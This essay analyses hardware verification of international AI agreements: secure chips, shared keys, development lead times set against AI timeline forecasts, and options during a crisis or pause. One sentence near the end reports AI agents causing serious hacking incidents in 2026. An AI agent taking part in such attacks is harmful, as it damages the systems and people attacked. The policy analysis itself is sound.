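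Governments could begin with parts that are easy to replace, such as firmware and network cards. CNAS (2024) suggests starting with tamper-evident chips in places inspectors can occasionally visit, then hardening later generations. Petrie and colleagues describe a similar path that starts with existing confidential computing, a custom network card, locks, seals and cameras. Using these systems would show where they fail. If governments later negotiated an agreement, experts from both sides could review the design, take apart sample components and agree on a better version.

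Chipmakers could also include a dormant feature that stays off until an agreement requires it. Intel already sells processors with functions that customers can activate after purchase. A dormant feature would avoid the wait for a new chip generation, but it could contain an undiscovered flaw, and buyers might not believe it was off. These drawbacks matter less for a circuit that signs reports than for one that can disable the chip.

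Pilots and red-teaming, in which experts try to break a system before real attackers do, would reveal more than design reviews alone. Baker and colleagues suggest pilot programs with AI companies and a contest run by the US standards agency NIST. University researchers have found many of the recent flaws in commercial hardware, so public testing can work. Open designs make such testing easier and would let foreign experts look for backdoors. They also help attackers, which is a good reason to publish a design before mass production, while flaws are still cheap to fix. To encourage adoption without an early mandate, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) proposes research funding and export licenses conditional on security features.

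Sharing control of the keys would reduce the danger of abuse. Suppose five states each hold a key and any three can authorize a change. If each key independently has a 5% chance of theft, the chance that a thief gets three or more is about 0.1%. Requiring all five keys would protect better against theft, but if each state had a 5% chance of refusing a needed update, the chance of a deadlock would be 23%. The thefts would not be independent if all five states stored their keys on the same flawed hardware. Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative because nobody has built a prototype or settled what happens when a state doesn't respond.

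### Ship now or wait two years

A small example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose chipmakers can ship an imperfect feature today or a better one in two years, and an agreement begins in four years. The imperfect feature has a 50% chance of still being trustworthy by then, and the better one 80%. The world's AI computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, nobody retires old chips, and every new chip gets the feature once it is available. If $p$ is the chance that the feature is trustworthy, $T$ the number of years until the agreement and $s$ the number of years until the feature ships, the expected share of capacity that inspectors can rely on is

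$$p\,(1 - 2.5^{-(T-s)}).$$

The last column of the table covers a third option, in which chipmakers ship the imperfect feature now and put the better one in new chips after two years.

| Assumptions | Imperfect feature now | Better feature in two years | One after the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Agreement begins in three years | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Agreement begins in two and a half years | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
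| Firmware updates repair 80% of failures | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Work on the first feature delays the second by a year | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| An unnoticed failure does as much harm as a success does good | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If chipmakers can ship only one feature, waiting is better under the original assumptions. Shipping now is better if the agreement comes sooner or if updates can repair most failures. Shipping both looks best in the first four rows, but it loses its advantage if the first feature delays the second by a year or if false assurance is very harmful.

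The probabilities are invented, and the scores leave out buyers' trust and the cost of recalls. The scores also understate one drawback of waiting. If chipmakers waited, 16% of the world's computing capacity would have no verification feature at all when the agreement begins, compared with 2.6% if they shipped now. That difference matters most under a low compute threshold.

A pilot could improve the second feature without putting the first into every chip. If its lessons raised the second feature's chance of being trustworthy from 80% to 90%, waiting for that feature would score 0.76, while shipping the imperfect first feature everywhere and learning the same lessons would score 0.82. But if unnoticed failures were as harmful as in the last row, both approaches would score 0.67, and the pilot would put far fewer chips at risk.

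## AI timelines and whether the window is long enough

Whether chipmakers should ship an imperfect feature or wait for a better one depends on how soon an agreement will need it, which in turn depends on how soon dangerous AI systems arrive. In November 2026, several forecasters moved their predicted arrival dates forward by years, to 2027. If they are right, very little of the hardware described so far will be ready in time.

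### When each tool could be ready

Suppose serious, well-funded work begins in January 2027. Scher and Thiergart expect a processor and enclosure fitted to existing servers to take 1 to 3 years. They allow 2 to 5 years for new chips with stronger security, including the time for those chips to spread through the world's stock. Petrie and Aarne think companies could deploy FlexHEG within 2 to 4 years if it proves easy to add to today's hardware. If it requires redesigned chips, they estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years. The longest estimate, 5.5 to 8 years, adds Ansari's four years of deployment to CNAS's 1.5 to 4 years of development.

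| Tool | Lead time | Ready if work starts in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware change | 1–2 months | Early 2027 |
| Network devices outside the chip | Several months at best | Second half of 2027 at best |
| Added processor and enclosure | 1–3 years | 2028–2030 |
| FlexHEG on existing hardware, if easy to add | 2–4 years | 2029–2031 |
| New chips, Scher and Thiergart's estimate | 2–5 years | 2029–2032 |
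| New chips, Petrie and Aarne's estimate | 3.7–7.9 years | Autumn 2030–late 2034 |
| New chips, CNAS and Ansari's estimates combined | 5.5–8 years | Mid-2032–start of 2035 |

These dates are estimates, and each year's delay in starting makes them a year later. The firmware figure covers making the change but not securing it against attack by a state.

### What the forecasts predict

The best-known forecasts are about different events. One is the arrival of an automated coder, an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount, to mid-2030. In August the project moved its forecast dates slightly earlier.

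The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that OpenAI wants to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance work on deep learning and alignment. This is a target rather than a forecast, and a system could meet it and still need people to direct it.

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, so the two figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

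None of these events is exactly $D$, the arrival of the capability that an agreement is meant to prevent. An automated coder would probably come before $D$ because it can speed up AI research without being catastrophically dangerous. AGI as the institute defines it could come well after $D$, since an AI system doesn't have to outperform good lawyers and accountants to be dangerous.

The August forecast also shows how sensitive these dates are to today's measurements. One of its methods starts from coding uplift $u$, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that $u - 1$ doubles at regular intervals $T_d$. The time until uplift rises from $u_0$ to $u_1$ is then

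$$t = T_d \log_2 \frac{u_1 - 1}{u_0 - 1}.$$

Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. These put the automated coder 21 months away, in about May 2028. He treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound for today's uplift, based on a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Starting from 1.04 gives over 44 months, or spring 2030. Uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers now can therefore shift the result by almost two years.

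### Why some forecasts moved to 2027

METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining data inside Anthropic and published their findings on November 5. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%.

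All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their simple extrapolations predict the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The median was February 2027 in the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold speedup.

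These results agree partly because they share evidence, most of it from METR's findings or Anthropic's own reports. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make recent growth look faster. But METR warned that its figures could understate future progress if AI automates more of the research.

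Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agreed that AI was speeding up the work but said it was hard to tell by how much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

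METR's findings are good evidence that progress has sped up at one leading company, but much weaker evidence for a particular arrival date. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after a single report. It could move back just as quickly, and a five-year chip program can't adjust to changes that fast in either direction.

### The timing condition with three arrival dates

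The slack in the timing condition is the time available minus the lead time. The table below shows it in years, counting from January 2027. I assume three arrival dates for the capability and use 2036, Ansari's optimistic date, for the end of today's concentration in chipmaking. In the last column, concentration ends long before the capability arrives, so the time available runs only to 2036.

| Tool | Capability at the end of 2027 | At the start of 2033 | In 2050 |
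|---|---|---|---|
| Added processor and enclosure | −2 to 0 | 3 to 5 | 6 to 8 |
| New chips, Scher and Thiergart | −4 to −1 | 1 to 4 | 4 to 7 |
| New chips, Petrie and Aarne | −6.9 to −2.7 | −1.9 to 2.3 | 1.1 to 5.3 |
| New chips, CNAS and Ansari | −7 to −4.5 | −2 to 0.5 | 1 to 3.5 |

**Arrival in 2027 or 2028.** No new chip would be ready by the end of 2027, and an added processor would be ready only if everything went as fast as possible. Governments would have to use firmware, simple network devices, whistleblowers, interviews and inspectors who count chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible even at very short notice, because more access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors could read a developer's code instead of relying on a chip to report what it ran. To protect secrets, they might have to live on site with limited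 contact with home. Rapid AI progress would make this a little easier to accept, because the secrets they saw could be out of date within months or a couple of years.

Scher and Thiergart also favor a retrofit that limits bandwidth. Inspectors would let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. The slow connection could carry text answers but not the updates that chips exchange in training. This needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. However, the methods behind Covenant-72B cut training traffic about 4,400-fold, so the limit would have to be much tighter than one meant to block ordinary training.

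All of these methods need the other government's permission, and neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to inspections. If the capability arrives this early, getting that permission is a bigger obstacle than engineering.

**Arrival in the early 2030s** is the case where the argument for urgency is strongest, because the starting date can decide whether the hardware exists in time. Work begun in January 2027 would produce new chips before 2033 on Scher and Thiergart's estimate, and might do so on the other two. Starting in January 2029 would take two years off every figure in the middle column. The chips would then be at least a year and a half late on the longest estimate, and on Petrie and Aarne's they would be ready in time only if nearly everything went well.

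Starting two years sooner helps only if the capability arrives between the two completion dates, so how much the head start should count depends on how likely that is. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. If the 20% between those dates is spread evenly, each year gets 4%. A tool that takes five years to develop would be ready in 2032 instead of 2034, which improves its chance of being in time by about eight percentage points. For a tool that takes one year, ready in 2028 instead of 2030, the same method gives an improvement of about 35 points.

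This calculation uses the automated coder as a stand-in for the dangerous capability, and the November revision has since shifted probability toward the early years. Even so, eight points seems worth the roughly $30 million that Ammann and Dalrymple proposed for a prototype program. If money or engineers are short, the quick tools should come first.

**Arrival decades from now.** If the capability arrives in 2050, even the slowest hardware program has time to finish, but the concentration of supply may lapse first. If it lapsed in 2032 instead of 2036, the slack in the last column would shrink by four years, and tools that took the longest estimated time would arrive too late for states to impose them through their control of supply. Tools that both sides accept don't depend on that control, so they would have at least 15 years to spare. Governments would have time to test several designs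 and discard the bad ones, but they would still need to record chip sales from the start.

### How much time an alarm would leave

Governments may not act until something alarms them, such as a serious incident or an AI system that clearly outperforms human researchers. The time left after that depends on takeoff speed, which is how fast AI capability rises once AI systems do much of the work of AI research. If the alarm comes $\tau$ years before the dangerous capability, a government that has prepared nothing needs

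$$R + P + I < \tau.$$

A government that already has finished, manufactured devices needs only $I < \tau$.

Forecasters disagree about $\tau$. Tom Davidson's simple model, which Lifland and colleagues cite, puts superintelligence about a year away if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. In August the AI Futures Project made very fast takeoffs less likely in its own model by including the time needed to train a new system before better methods pay off. Halstead also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of his simulations to allow for steps that can't run in parallel. With six months' warning, inspectors could use only what was already in place or took weeks to install, but Scher and Thiergart's estimate implies that five years would be long enough for new chips even if work started at the alarm.

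Faster AI research would also reduce the compute needed for a violation. If the pace of algorithmic progress doubled, a threefold annual fall in compute requirements would become ninefold. A capability that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents would then need only 1,000 after 2.1 years instead of 4.2.

The same AI systems could help engineers build verification tools. Petrie and colleagues suggest having them write the software that checks claims about a chip's work, and devoting at least as much compute to other AI systems that look for mistakes in that software. This would mostly shorten research. If AI halved CNAS's development time, the longest estimate would fall from 5.5–8 years to 4.75–6, because deployment would still take four years. A fast takeoff therefore probably shortens $D$ by more than it shortens the work on hardware.

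AI could strengthen the attackers too. Scher and Thiergart note that security planners' worst case today is an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. They think that once AI matches human experts, the worst case might look more like 100,000 AI systems. Hardware that takes years to replace would be the hardest part of a verification system to repair after such an attack. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to design tools now to withstand superintelligent AI, so verification has to work before such AI exists.

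### What a crisis could speed up

A crisis could make some steps much shorter. A government can admit inspectors as soon as it decides to, and it can pay several teams to develop competing designs so that one failure doesn't cause years of delay. It could also order owners to switch off old chips instead of waiting for them to go out of use.

The price of that order depends on how fast chipmakers can replace the lost capacity. If the world's capacity $K$ has been growing by a factor $g$ each year and production continues on the same path, the new chips made in $t$ years add up to $K(g^t - 1)$. They equal the old stock when

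$$t = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln g}.$$

This takes about nine months at 2.5-fold growth and about 20 months at 1.5-fold growth. Losing most AI services for that long would be very expensive, but a frightened government might accept it. The order would not address hidden chips.

Petrie and colleagues outline a gentler response, in which governments react to an incident by extending verification systems that some data centers already use. They would start with the leading AI developers, then cover other sites where those companies might run secret projects. Both sides would rely on the imperfect system while their experts worked on a better one. This could save years, but only if a working system existed before the incident.

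Money and political will can't shorten every step. Making a chip, testing it and correcting any mistakes in its circuits would still take many months. Researchers need time to find flaws, and adding more researchers doesn't guarantee that they will find the important flaws sooner. New fabs and memory plants take years to build.

A crisis may not produce the political will either. AI agents caused several serious hacking incidents in 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

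### Whether short timelines make long hardware programs pointless

If a dangerous system is likely in 2027 or 2028, chips that arrive in the 2030s seem useless, and the engineers designing them could work on network taps instead. Petrie and colleagues accept that this objection may be right. They still think the research is worth funding, because better chip security also protects model weights from theft, and less secure versions of the chips could help with domestic regulation. A few prototypes would be enough for two states to test a model together without revealing its details. They add that verification would still matter after advanced AI had transformed the world.

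The point about prototypes is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on replacing the world's chips. The last point is weaker because tools designed in 2027 might not be secure in such a world.

A better answer is that $D$ can be postponed. The November forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, but Lifland and colleagues themselves call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Suppose inspectors could use quick, intrusive methods to verify a pause that delayed the capability from the end of 2027 to the end of 2030. Added processors would be ready in time on every published estimate, and new chips on the faster estimates. States could gradually replace the most intrusive inspections with these devices, which might make the pause easier to sustain.

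The pause would become harder to verify as it went on. If research continued, the compute needed for a violation would fall 27-fold over the three years, even at the threefold annual rate. Under short timelines, a long hardware program therefore makes sense only alongside tools that can be deployed quickly and can sustain a pause until the hardware is ready.
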